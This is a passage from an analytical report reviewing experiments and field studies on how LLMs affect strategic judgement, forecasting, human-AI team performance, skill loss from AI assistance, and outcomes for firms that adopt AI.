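Neither gain is statistically significant, but the chatbot may still have had an effect. With the two rows combined, 58% of people without the chatbot and 65% of those with it chose correctly. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 18, so an experiment of this size cannot rule out the 14-point gain that the hypothetical grocery team made with its tool switched on. Researchers would need nearly 1,500 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65%.

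When Kanis and colleagues used a different pair of start-ups, one for a milk frother and one for an electric wagon, the chatbot did significantly improve picks under time pressure. But in the main experiment, they excluded 37% of the participants who had both the chatbot and the time limit, against under 8% in the other groups, mostly because people failed to complete the task properly or didn't use the chatbot. Counting everyone reduces the gain under time pressure from about 11 points to 7. Each version also used only one pair of start-ups, so the chatbot may have helped or hurt for reasons specific to those products.

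The chatbot had a much clearer effect on how people thought about the problem. Without a time limit, its users' lists covered an average of 9.4 categories, such as costs or industry structure, compared with 4.1 for people working alone. The chatbot users made fewer points within each category. The share of points about something other than the customer and the market rose from 17% to 42%. Heshmati and Csaszar's business students had also learned to look beyond the customer, and their predictions improved.

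Broader lists did not clearly help here, perhaps because participants could produce them by copying the chatbot's output. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to offer ten pros and ten cons, labelled with the same ten categories that they later used to measure breadth. Chatbot users also remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves, felt less ownership of their lists and reported more information overload.

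The chatbot's answers may not have helped much with the choice either. In a sample answer about the charging device, which failed, the importance weights add up to 57 for the pros and 56 for the cons. The researchers had also told the chatbot to use only information from the videos, to keep it from inventing facts. This setup was a fair test of an assistant that organises arguments, but managers often ask an LLM for outside knowledge or a recommendation.

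In an experiment with about 300 managers and executives, consulting ChatGPT made share-price forecasts worse. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes how participants saw a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the chipmaker, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. Some then discussed the question in small groups, while others consulted ChatGPT and could not talk to colleagues. Everyone then gave a revised forecast. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that, on average, the ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by $5.11 and the discussion group lowered its forecasts by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than its original ones, while the discussion group's proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give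 prices to the cent, which the researchers treat as a sign of overconfidence.

Because the researchers assigned people at random, the experiment is good evidence that ChatGPT raised these executives' forecasts relative to discussion. It is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT makes executives less accurate, because all 300 forecasts were of Nvidia's share price on one date, and a higher price could have reversed the result. If both groups had started with an average forecast of $130, their revised averages would have been $135.11 with ChatGPT and $127.80 with discussion, and the ChatGPT group's average would have been closer if the price had ended above about $131.50. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment also lacked live market data, and no group used ChatGPT and discussion together, as many firms would.

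The same tilt may appear with other shares. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs project recent trends too far forward, even though the returns of individual stocks tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were too optimistic and their ranges too narrow. A planning team that asks an LLM about a booming market might get the same kind of answer, but forecasting share prices over a month is very different from deciding whether to enter that market.

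### Models that judge alone

An LLM working without people can do far better than any of these results might suggest. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) ran a prediction tournament on 30 American technology ventures still raising money on Kickstarter. The ventures all launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers deposited the predictions publicly before anyone knew the results, so no model could have memorised the answers.

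Models and people read the same anonymous summaries of 30 ventures, each about 500 words long. About 20 LLMs compared every venture with every other in both orders, for 870 comparisons each, and the researchers ranked the ventures by how many comparisons they won. A group of 346 managers made three of these comparisons each. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 ventures on paper, on camera and without using any technology.

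The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted order and the order of money raised:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the number of places between a venture's predicted and true rank, and n is the number of ventures, 30. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. Rearranging the formula gives the typical size of a miss (the root mean square of d).

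| Evaluator | Rank correlation | Typical miss | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 6 places | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 places | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 11 places | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 12 places | 52% | under 50% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 12 places | 50% | 19% |

The last column compares the money raised by an evaluator's top five picks with the money raised by the true top five. On this measure the managers did about as well as the good models and much better than the best investor. They were poor at ranking the mediocre ventures but good at spotting the few big successes. The best-funded venture raised about $482,000, roughly two-fifths of the top-five total, so an evaluator's score depends a good deal on whether that venture was among its picks. An investor who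 can back only five ventures would care more about this measure than about the correlation.

The models' lead over the managers in rank correlation is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). Their lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and three investors are a small sample of experts. The paper's introduction gives the best person's accuracy on pairs as roughly 60%, rather than the 67% in its results, which makes the gap look larger than it was. Each comparison in the managers' ranking reflects little more than one person's opinion, so the ranking isn't a fair test of how well 346 people could do if they pooled their views on every pair.

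Gemini's 0.74 is also the best of about 20 scores, picked out after the results came in, whereas a firm has to choose its model beforehand. It might have chosen a Claude model, since these were among the strongest on general tests at the time, but they came near the bottom of the LLMs here. When the researchers repeated the exercise on 26 other projects, the scores were somewhat lower, though Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models again ranked among the best.

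Even with those reservations, the tournament is good evidence that a strong LLM can predict outcomes better than experienced managers on this kind of task. But Kickstarter campaigns, while convenient to study, are unlike many strategic decisions. Their results arrive within weeks and measure money pledged rather than profit, and the evaluator does not have to run the venture afterwards.

Acquisitions are clearly strategic, and the gain from prediction looks smaller there. Qu, Kumar and Tong (2026), in *The Role of Predictions in Acquisition Decision Making*, trained a machine-learning model, not an LLM, on 10,590 deals by American companies from 1976 to 2012. They then used it to predict how the buyer's share price would react to each of 2,647 deals from the following decade. No manager saw the predictions, so this was a test on past data, not an experiment with people.

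The model got the direction of the reaction right in 1,530 of the later deals, or 57.8%. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right in 1,525, only five fewer. Qu and colleagues compare the model's result with 50% for a coin toss and with the 51.8% of earlier deals that had a positive reaction. The predictions still carried some information, since investors reacted positively to 60% of the deals for which the model predicted a positive reaction and to 50% of the others. The model explained about 4% of the variation in reactions, which is normal for share prices.

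A small edge can be worth a lot when the stakes are large. Qu and colleagues calculate that if buyers had dropped every deal with a negative prediction, they would have avoided $13.5 billion in net losses of market value. They would have given up 683 deals, including 339 that investors reacted to positively. The estimate is based on investors' first response rather than on whether the mergers worked, and investors can be wrong too.

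Allen and McDonald tested something closer to making strategy over time. They had 34 LLMs play Back Bay Battery, a business-school teaching simulation. The player runs a battery maker for eight years, setting prices and dividing a limited research budget between an established technology, which brings in 80% of revenue at the start, and a new one. Investment in the new technology takes years to pay off, if it pays off at all. The researchers changed the names of the company and its products so that the models would not recognise the game. The score averages total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, each scaled from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best.

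GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the game badly. Several models from around early 2025, led by OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the average of 249 MBA students who had played it in earlier years. More advanced models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, did worse than the students. In the terms used earlier in this report, GPT-5 favoured exploitation too heavily over exploration. It made good profits but put little into the new technology, and in one run it stopped researching it altogether because of long lead times and a poor fit with the current market.

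These results depend partly on the scoring. The standard instructions did not tell the models what to aim for, and a player who assumes the goal is profit will lose marks on the other two measures. When the researchers told the models to concentrate on the new technology, GPT-5 improved only slightly, while o3-mini overspent on it and often lost its job in the game. The comparison with students is also loose, because they played at home while taking a course on this kind of problem. Still, a firm cannot assume that a newer model will give better strategic advice, and an upgrade could make the advice more cautious without anyone at the firm choosing that.

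### Why a person with AI can do worse than the AI

A manager who can consult an LLM that predicts better than they do often still does worse than the LLM alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most involved older kinds of AI, and few concerned anything like strategy.

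Some arithmetic shows how the loss can arise. Suppose a manager and an AI each say which of two ventures will do better. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the manager sticks to her own view in a share x of the disagreements, with no sense of which ones she has right, then

accuracy together = a − x(a − h)

where a is the AI's accuracy and h is hers. With the tournament's figures of 79% for Gemini and 56% for the managers, a manager who overrules the AI in half of the disagreements ends up at 67.5%. She does better than she would alone and worse than the AI. If she could somehow tell every time which of them was right, and their errors were independent, the two together would reach about 91%. So a person can add a great deal to a better forecaster, but only by knowing when to overrule it.

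Vaccaro and her colleagues found that adding AI tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task. When the AI was better, people and AI together tended to do worse than the AI alone. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising bad advice about it. The consultants are an exception, since most could solve the difficult case alone but many still accepted GPT-4's wrong answer.

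Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde also report that human-AI teams did not beat the best model, but the researchers formed these teams by combining finished rankings after the tournament, in which no person worked with an AI. Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, below Gemini's own 0.74. This suggests that averaging a strong forecaster's ranking with a weaker one's can make it less accurate. The study did not test what would happen if the investor could read and question Gemini's reasoning.

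Reading an AI's reasoning also carries a risk, because an explanation may persuade people to follow bad advice. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), Jacqueline Lane and colleagues had 72 experts and 156 other screeners assess 48 proposals for a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation. Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without it. On the criteria that called for personal judgement, they followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave an explanation. That is useful if the advice is right, but the rate of agreement doesn't show whether it was. GPT-4 is also outdated, and current models write more persuasive explanations.

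The design of the tool may matter as much as its accuracy. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde cite work by Camuffo and colleagues (2026), who found that users' tendency to examine an AI's answers critically or delegate to it passively depended on whether they had a structured assistant or a general chatbot. A firm could also ask managers to record their own forecast before they see the AI's. This would preserve their independent view and, over time, show them which disagreements with the AI they tend to be right about.

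### What changes after the first session

Nobody can build up that record in one sitting. Participants in the start-up experiment sent the chatbot fewer than four messages on average, and they might have learned to ask better questions with practice. Kanis and colleagues list their single measurement as a limitation and say they could not tell whether LLMs help weaker decision-makers while harming stronger ones. An hour is also too short for anyone to lose a skill. They found that chatbot users remembered fewer of their own points, which may hint at later skill loss, but this measures memory for a list rather than the ability to judge a business.

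Participants also have no time to change how much they trust the AI. The executives who forecast Nvidia's price found out who was right only a month later, and they did not return to make another forecast. Some might have stopped using ChatGPT after a bad result. If Nvidia had soared instead, one lucky month might have led them to trust it more. In ordinary use, managers go through many rounds of forecasts and results, and the supplier may replace the model partway through.

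These experiments also leave out rivals. The tournament's predictions had no effect on which ventures the public funded. If many investors used the same model to choose start-ups, they would compete for the same ones and push up the price of a stake. Buyers of companies would face the same problem if their rivals had also learned which acquisitions the market would like. The predictions could stay just as accurate while the profit from acting on them disappeared. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde expect the advantage to move to firms with private data, better questions and the ability to act quickly on a forecast, all of which take much longer than a single session to develop.

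## Experiments with repeated use and with the AI taken away

A planning team's score in its third year with an AI system reflects both the system's current help and any lasting effect of earlier help on the team's members. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe how an experiment can separate the two. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, most of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with how people change with repeated use.

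### Separating present help from past help

The method compares people by whether they have the AI now and whether they had it before. The hypothetical grocery team scored 60 before it had any AI. Three years later, it scored 74 with the tool on and 52 with it off. Suppose similar teams spent those three years without AI and still score 60, but score 70 when researchers first give them the tool.

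| | AI off today | AI on today |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI before | 60 | 70 |
| Had the AI for three years | 52 | 74 |

Wang and Baiocchi define four quantities, each of which is a difference between two of these cells.

| Quantity | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | AI today for the first time, against never having it | 70 − 60 = +10 |
| Habituation effect | AI all along, against AI today for the first time | 74 − 70 = +4 |
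| Global effect | AI all along, against never having it | 74 − 60 = +14 |
| Skilling effect | AI all along but not today, against never having it | 52 − 60 = −8 |

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect. In the example, the team has become better at using the tool and worse at working without it, so a firm that measured only assisted performance would see steady progress. A negative skilling effect can mean that people lost a skill or that they learned less than they would have without the AI.

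The teams that never had the AI are essential to the calculation. If ordinary experience had raised their score from 60 to 63, the skilling effect would be −11, but comparing the adopting team's scores before and after would still give −8.

Some trials randomly choose, for each decision, whether to show the AI's advice. This biases the comparison when people carry habits from one decision to the next, because someone who has already seen plenty of advice no longer represents a person without AI. If occasional access changed the grocery teams as much as constant access did, such a trial would show a gain of 22 (74 versus 52), even though adopting the tool had gained them only 14.

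Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the AI and some never do, while others start or stop at staggered times. It needs at least two decision-makers for every decision in the sequence, so a trial covering twelve quarterly planning decisions would need at least 24 teams, and many more for precise results. The method also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout, which is hard to ensure with a commercial LLM.

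### Early harm and early benefit

An unfamiliar tool may do harm at first and help once people have learned to use it, so the immediate and habituation effects can have opposite signs. If a team's score drops from 60 to 55 on first use and reaches 66 after a year, the immediate effect is −5 and the habituation effect is +11. A firm that relied on a one-day experiment would reject a tool that would have helped it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before people use the tool on actual decisions, or an interface that is easier to learn.

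A benefit can also fade. If a team's score rose from 60 to 70 on first use and fell to 57 after a year, the immediate effect would be +10 and the habituation effect −13. People may have started to accept every recommendation, or they may have tired of the tool and begun to ignore it even when it was right. These habits need different remedies but cannot be told apart from the scores alone, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing users as well. A firm could then retrain people periodically or show advice only where it is likely to help.

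The single-session experiments on strategic judgement measured little more than the immediate effect, so their results are compatible with either pattern.

### Testing people after the AI has gone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the larger tests of the skilling effect, carried out with nearly a thousand mathematics pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The pupils came from about fifty classrooms and took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, some with a version prompted to give hints but not answers, and some without AI.

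The plain chatbot raised grades on the practice problems by 48%, and the tutoring version raised them by 127%. In an exam without AI, pupils who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) puts this loss at 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a median pupil to about the 42nd percentile. The same survey puts the tutoring group almost exactly level with the pupils who had no AI.

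The hints prevented the harm, but pupils who had more than doubled their practice grades still learned no more than the control group. Practice grades were therefore a poor guide to learning. Pupils who used AI, including high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where Hamsa Bastani teaches.

In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested whether chess players who understand this danger limit their own use of AI. The 216 players were all chess club members with at least a year of training, and they practised at home for 12 weeks, according to Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026). They played against a chess program set to their own level. The software alerted everyone automatically at critical positions,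 and one group could also ask it to reveal the best move, according to the *Research platform overview* on Poulidis's website.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that performance improved by 64% among players who had only the automatic tips and by 30% among those who could ask for more. A gap remained when the researchers retested the players some weeks after training ended. Players with the option to ask for help used it sparingly at first, but by the end of the three months they were revealing a move every three or four turns. They knew this was unwise, and one told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Strong players overused the option too, and those who played for enjoyment were somewhat better at holding back.

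This result challenges an assumption of Caosun and Aral's model. The model concludes that a worker who sets her own AI use can never end up worse off by her own standards, but this requires her to act on her long-term interests, and many of these players did not. However, the experiment had no group without AI, so although it shows that players learned less with help on request than with rationed help, it doesn't show that they learned less than they would have from ordinary practice.

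Delayed tests like this one can detect forgetting that happens after an immediate test. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests*, describes another experiment, in which students who had studied with AI tended to remember less when tested weeks later.

### Learning less within an hour

Using AI can reduce how much working adults learn in a single session. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could consult GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. This would put a typical AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the other group. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Both researchers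 are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them a good deal.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on what people asked the AI for. Seven programmers who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Four who had the AI write all their code finished fastest but averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the seven may just have been more curious. The same caution applies to advice that staff should use AI "in the right way", because the staff who do so may be the ones who would have learned anyway.

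Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, dealt with part of this problem by randomly varying the penalty for asking for help. They had 124 graduates use a set of clues to put six objects in order, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. Each correct solution earned a point. Participants lost either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point for each request for help, which revealed the right place for one object.

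| Group | Average gain in unaided speed (correct objects per minute) |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1.95 |
| Expensive help | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 1.32 |

Every group improved, so the experiment is not evidence that AI destroyed a skill. The order of the gains fits the idea that easy access to AI help slows learning, but the evidence for a difference between the group with easy access and the group without AI is weak (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test). In the final round, all three groups were equally accurate, but the group that had had easy access took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI.

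How long participants worked before asking for help predicted their improvement better than how often they asked. One extra minute of independent work, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. Participants chose how long to think, so independent work may not have caused the difference. Wu and colleagues also found that they overestimated what the AI's users could later do alone when they relied on scores achieved with the AI available. A partner who promotes analysts based on AI-assisted reports could make the same mistake.

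AI use may reduce people's willingness to keep trying as well as their skill. Wu and colleagues cite experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which AI assistance made people less persistent and worse at working independently.

### A month of conversations about fake news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked participants in three sessions over four weeks to judge whether news pictures and their headlines were real or fake. In each session, people judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. The analysis covers 67 of the 105 people recruited, because many dropped out or failed attention checks.

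The chatbot raised accuracy on the items people discussed with it by about 21 percentage points. The gain was 22 points in the first session and 26 in the last. But accuracy on new items, which people judged alone straight after the conversations, fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Nearly all of this fall came from failures to spot fakes.

The scores from the start of each session make it doubtful that the 15.3-point fall reflects severe deskilling. Before using the AI that day, people were 6.8 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. A lasting loss of skill should have shown up clearly in these scores too. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness after the conversations explains part of the larger fall. The study had no group without AI, so they also cannot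 rule out that people grew bored with the task over the month. The evidence better supports the conclusion that weeks of accurate help taught people no lasting skill.

The researchers classed 18 of the 67 participants as people who came to trust the AI and feel that it was teaching them. One complained in the first session that the AI cited no sources, but by week 4 credited it with teaching them to cross-check stories. Rani and colleagues describe this group as feeling more capable while their performance declined. But the declines they report are averages for all 67 participants, and they sorted people into types rather loosely, quoting the same participant as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence. Even so, the average scores don't support the belief that the AI was teaching people to spot fakes. Managers who say that AI has sharpened their judgement could be making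 the same mistake.

### Paying less attention to a better adviser

People can also make worse decisions while they still have the AI, if they stop paying attention to their own part of the work. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each. They had to pick the applicants who were best at maths, and he could check their choices because the applications came from survey data that included each person's maths score. He randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a poorer one or none, and told them which kind they had.

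Recruiters with better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with poorer AI. They also spent less time on each CV and more often chose the recommended candidate automatically. Recruiters with the poorer AI improved as they learned to work with it.

Dell'Acqua's model shows how this can happen. Suppose half the applicants are good, a careful check always gives the right answer, and a recruiter finds checking worth the effort only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. She then checks whenever the AI leaves her less than 80% sure. With an AI that is right 65% of the time on its own, she checks almost everything and gets 1.4% of her decisions wrong. With one that is right 75% of the time, she checks less and gets 4% wrong. Her error rate is back down to 1.2% when the AI is right 97% of the time. A more accurate AI can therefore lead to worse decisions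 over part of the range, much as in the Tuck School's model of workers who stop checking.

The experiment does not fit this explanation perfectly. Experienced recruiters drove the result, and they were also the most inclined to think for themselves. Dell'Acqua reports that this independence helped them with the poorer AI but hurt them with the perfect one. So part of the lost accuracy came from experts overruling correct AI recommendations rather than from inattention. The result does not justify buying worse software, because on many tasks the best AI may now be good enough that further improvement does no harm.

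When people defer to AI, their group can also lose knowledge that only some members hold, as March's model of organisational learning would suggest. In experiments and simulations of AI advice, people's answers became individually more accurate but also more alike, and simulated groups of advised people did far worse than groups without AI. Personalising the advice reduced the damage. A strategy committee is particularly vulnerable because its value depends on members contributing different information.

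### Designs meant to protect learning

One remedy for overreliance is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. De Jong's *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reviews experiments on this and similar methods, which reduce overreliance on average but work best for people who enjoy effortful thinking. In one of de Jong's own experiments, people engaged when they felt able to solve the problem themselves and otherwise relied on the AI. This is a drawback for strategy, where the hardest questions are often the most important.

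Researchers have tested these devices mainly within single sessions, so nobody can be very confident that they preserve skill. de Jong raises the possibility that professionals who reflect only when prompted could lose the habit of reflecting on their own. The prompts also slow people down, so a firm that judges its staff by speed may soon switch the prompts off.

The evidence for hints is better, since they largely removed the harm to the Turkish pupils. Some AI teaching also improves learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a test of 274 people on mathematics, in which the learning gain was 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% with no help. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a university physics course in which an AI tutor designed by researchers outperformed active-learning classes.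 *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also found a benefit. The skilling effect can therefore be positive when the tool is built to teach. It is less clear how long the gains last, and *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, recommends following pupils for several months to find out.

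Decision support, by contrast, is usually designed to produce an answer. Designs that build skill may look worse in the short run. In the misinformation study, guiding questions from the chatbot were associated with lower accuracy during the discussion and higher accuracy afterwards. Rani and colleagues examined 21 conversational strategies, so a few correlations like these could arise by chance. But if the effect is real, a supplier that tunes its product for immediate accuracy would remove the questions that help users learn.

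| Design | Immediate accuracy | Later unaided performance |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Reduces overreliance and improves decisions in single sessions | Little evidence |
| Hints in place of answers | Large gains in practice for the Turkish pupils | No clear loss for the Turkish pupils, and gains from some tutoring tools |
| Help that the system rations | Not the main question in the chess trial | Better than help on request, with a gap still present weeks later |
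| Scheduled practice without AI | Not tested in these experiments | Not tested in these experiments |

The last row is the most frustrating, because scheduled practice is the easiest remedy for a planning team to adopt. A team could, for example, write every fourth market assessment without AI, though it would lose the tool's help on those assessments. The puzzle-solvers who worked longer on their own improved more, which is encouraging, but they chose to do so rather than being assigned to.

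### Pupils, puzzles and code as stand-ins for strategists

These experiments most closely resemble the training of junior analysts. Analysts learn to value a company or build a forecast by doing it many times, but AI now lets them deliver a spreadsheet without understanding it, as some of the programmers did with code. The effect appeared in both schoolchildren and professional programmers, so analysts are probably susceptible too. If firms draw their future strategists from these analysts, the damage could take a decade to affect board decisions.

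These results are much weaker evidence about a chief executive with twenty years of experience, because the pupils and programmers were learning something new and she would have to lose skill she already has. Of the experiments that tested people after a period with AI, the misinformation study came closest to measuring such a loss, and its start-of-session scores showed no clear decline. The longest training period was three months, which may be too short for established judgement to fade.

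Chess players and puzzle-solvers soon find out whether they were right, so they lose useful lessons when AI does their thinking. Boards get few such lessons from strategic decisions even without AI, so they stand to lose more learning by handing over the reading, drafting and argument that come before a decision than by handing over the decision. None of these experiments measured the effect of handing over that preparatory work.

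Researchers could study something closer to strategy by combining the kind of trial Caosun and Aral propose with a prediction task like Heshmati and Csaszar's. They could give only some planning teams an AI system for a year, then test half of each group with the system and half without it. They could then fill all four cells of the grocery example with real scores.

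## Firms followed for months or years after adoption

Company records cover real decisions, made with the firm's own money, over longer periods than those experiments. But they mostly contain figures for sales, profit and productivity, which can all improve while judgement stays the same. Suppose the hypothetical grocery chain buys software that forecasts demand for fresh food, and earns an extra $5 million a year by throwing less away. In the same year, the board opens a warehouse in the wrong town, which loses $3 million a year. Profit rises by $2 million a year, although the board has not got better at strategy.

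Much of the research on AI and firms provides little evidence about strategy. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2026), for example, examines how an online retailer's revenue changed when it used generative AI in seven workflows. The results are useful for understanding selling, but we can learn little from them about whether the retailer chose the right markets.

### Better-run firms adopt first

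Suppose half the firms in an industry are well run and produce $110,000 per worker, while the rest produce $100,000. If 60% of the well-run firms adopt AI and only 20% of the others do, adopters will average $107,500 and non-adopters about $103,300, a 4% lead even if AI has no effect on productivity.

According to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026), Calvino and Fontanelli found a similar pattern in France. French firms that used AI were more productive than those that didn't, mostly because the firms that adopted it were already more productive. Firms that developed their own AI were an exception.

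Babina, Fedyk and colleagues used the skills listed on employees' CVs to estimate how much American firms invested in AI between 2010 and 2018. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) summarises their finding that firms that invested more grew faster, mainly through product innovation. Product innovation is closer to strategy than cost-cutting is, because a firm has to choose which products to develop. But a firm with good ideas and plenty of money might both hire AI specialists and launch successful products, so the growth alone does not show that AI improved firms' choices.

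Buying an AI tool does not guarantee that staff will use it much, as Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026) stress in *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations*, a review of 197 articles. A study that counts every buyer as an adopter will therefore mix firms that rely on the software with firms whose staff ignore it, and will probably understate the effect of heavy use.

### Advice and the ability to choose among it

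Random assignment removes the selection problem. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly assigned 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as poultry farms, food stalls and internet cafés, to two groups. Nine in ten of the businesses earned about $15 to $340 a month in profit. Half of the owners got an adviser built on GPT-4 that they could question on WhatsApp. The others got links to standard business guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used. The researchers surveyed everyone three times beforehand and four times in the two months after the adviser became available, ending in early November 2023.

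On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on an index of revenue and profit (an estimated gain of 0.05 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). However, owners whose businesses had been in the stronger half beforehand did about 15% better than similar owners without the adviser, while those in the weaker half did about 8% worse. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% for the weaker half. After Otis and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they had run, the evidence was firmer for the loss (p = 0.02) than for the gain (p = 0.09).

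Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, an average of nearly 24 suggestions each, but they acted on different suggestions. Among weaker owners without the adviser, 39% described advertising or cutting prices. Access to the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their particular business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

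One owner in the weaker half sold milk and had lost customers after passing on a supplier's price rise. The adviser's suggestions included loyalty points, smaller portions and discounts for bulk purchases. The owner later tried to sell yoghurt as well, without success.

Otis and colleagues conclude that stronger owners were better at judging which suggestions would help them. This fits the earlier arithmetic on human-AI teams, in which a person improves on an AI's advice only by knowing when to reject it. Another possible explanation is that stronger owners had more cash to try suggestions properly. The trial cannot rule this out because owners' strength was not randomly assigned.

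The owners' reports of what they changed are better evidence about their choices than profit is. But most of these changes were small and easy to reverse, so the trial concerns day-to-day management more than strategy. An index of management practices, which might have picked up lasting learning, showed no clear change. The owners also had the adviser throughout, so the trial measured only how they performed with its help.

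In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning studied an earlier step, how firms work out where to use AI. Koning also worked on the Kenyan trial. The field experiment involved 515 high-growth start-ups on an online training programme. Every start-up got access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. About half, chosen at random, also studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

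The start-ups that studied the AI cases found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one of the start-ups, which automated its compliance checks and bid pricing without hiring technical staff. It went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks.

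Most of the revenue gain came from the top tenth of firms. A few large gains can nearly double an average. For example, if 100 start-ups would each have earned $1,000 without the case studies, and ten of them instead earn $10,000 while the other 90 still earn $1,000, average revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,900. A typical founder can therefore expect far less than 1.9 times the revenue.

Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered their plan for the trial in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* as the trial began, when 585 ventures had enrolled. Some later dropped out, so the comparison is fair only if the two groups lost similar ventures. The start-ups also reported their own uses of AI, and founders who had just studied examples may simply have found it easier to name uses.

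In the headline results, the start-ups that studied the cases also needed 39.5% less outside capital. The registered measure was how much investment founders expected to need, not how much they later raised or spent, so the lower figure could mean that AI had made growth cheaper or that the founders were too optimistic. The plan also included two measures that bear more directly on strategy than ten weeks of revenue does: whether each venture had abandoned its original idea by the end of the programme, and whether it was still operating six months later.

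### Where forecasts pay off

*The Power of Prediction* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran, 2021) covers a much longer period than these trials. It draws on a 2015 survey of more than 30,000 American factories, conducted with the Census Bureau. The survey asked how often each plant relied on statistical forecasts of things such as demand, production or staffing, and how often it had done so in 2010. More than 70% of plants already used such forecasts in 2010. Plants that used forecasts sold 1% to 3% more (roughly $464,000 to $918,000) than plants with the same inputs that did not.

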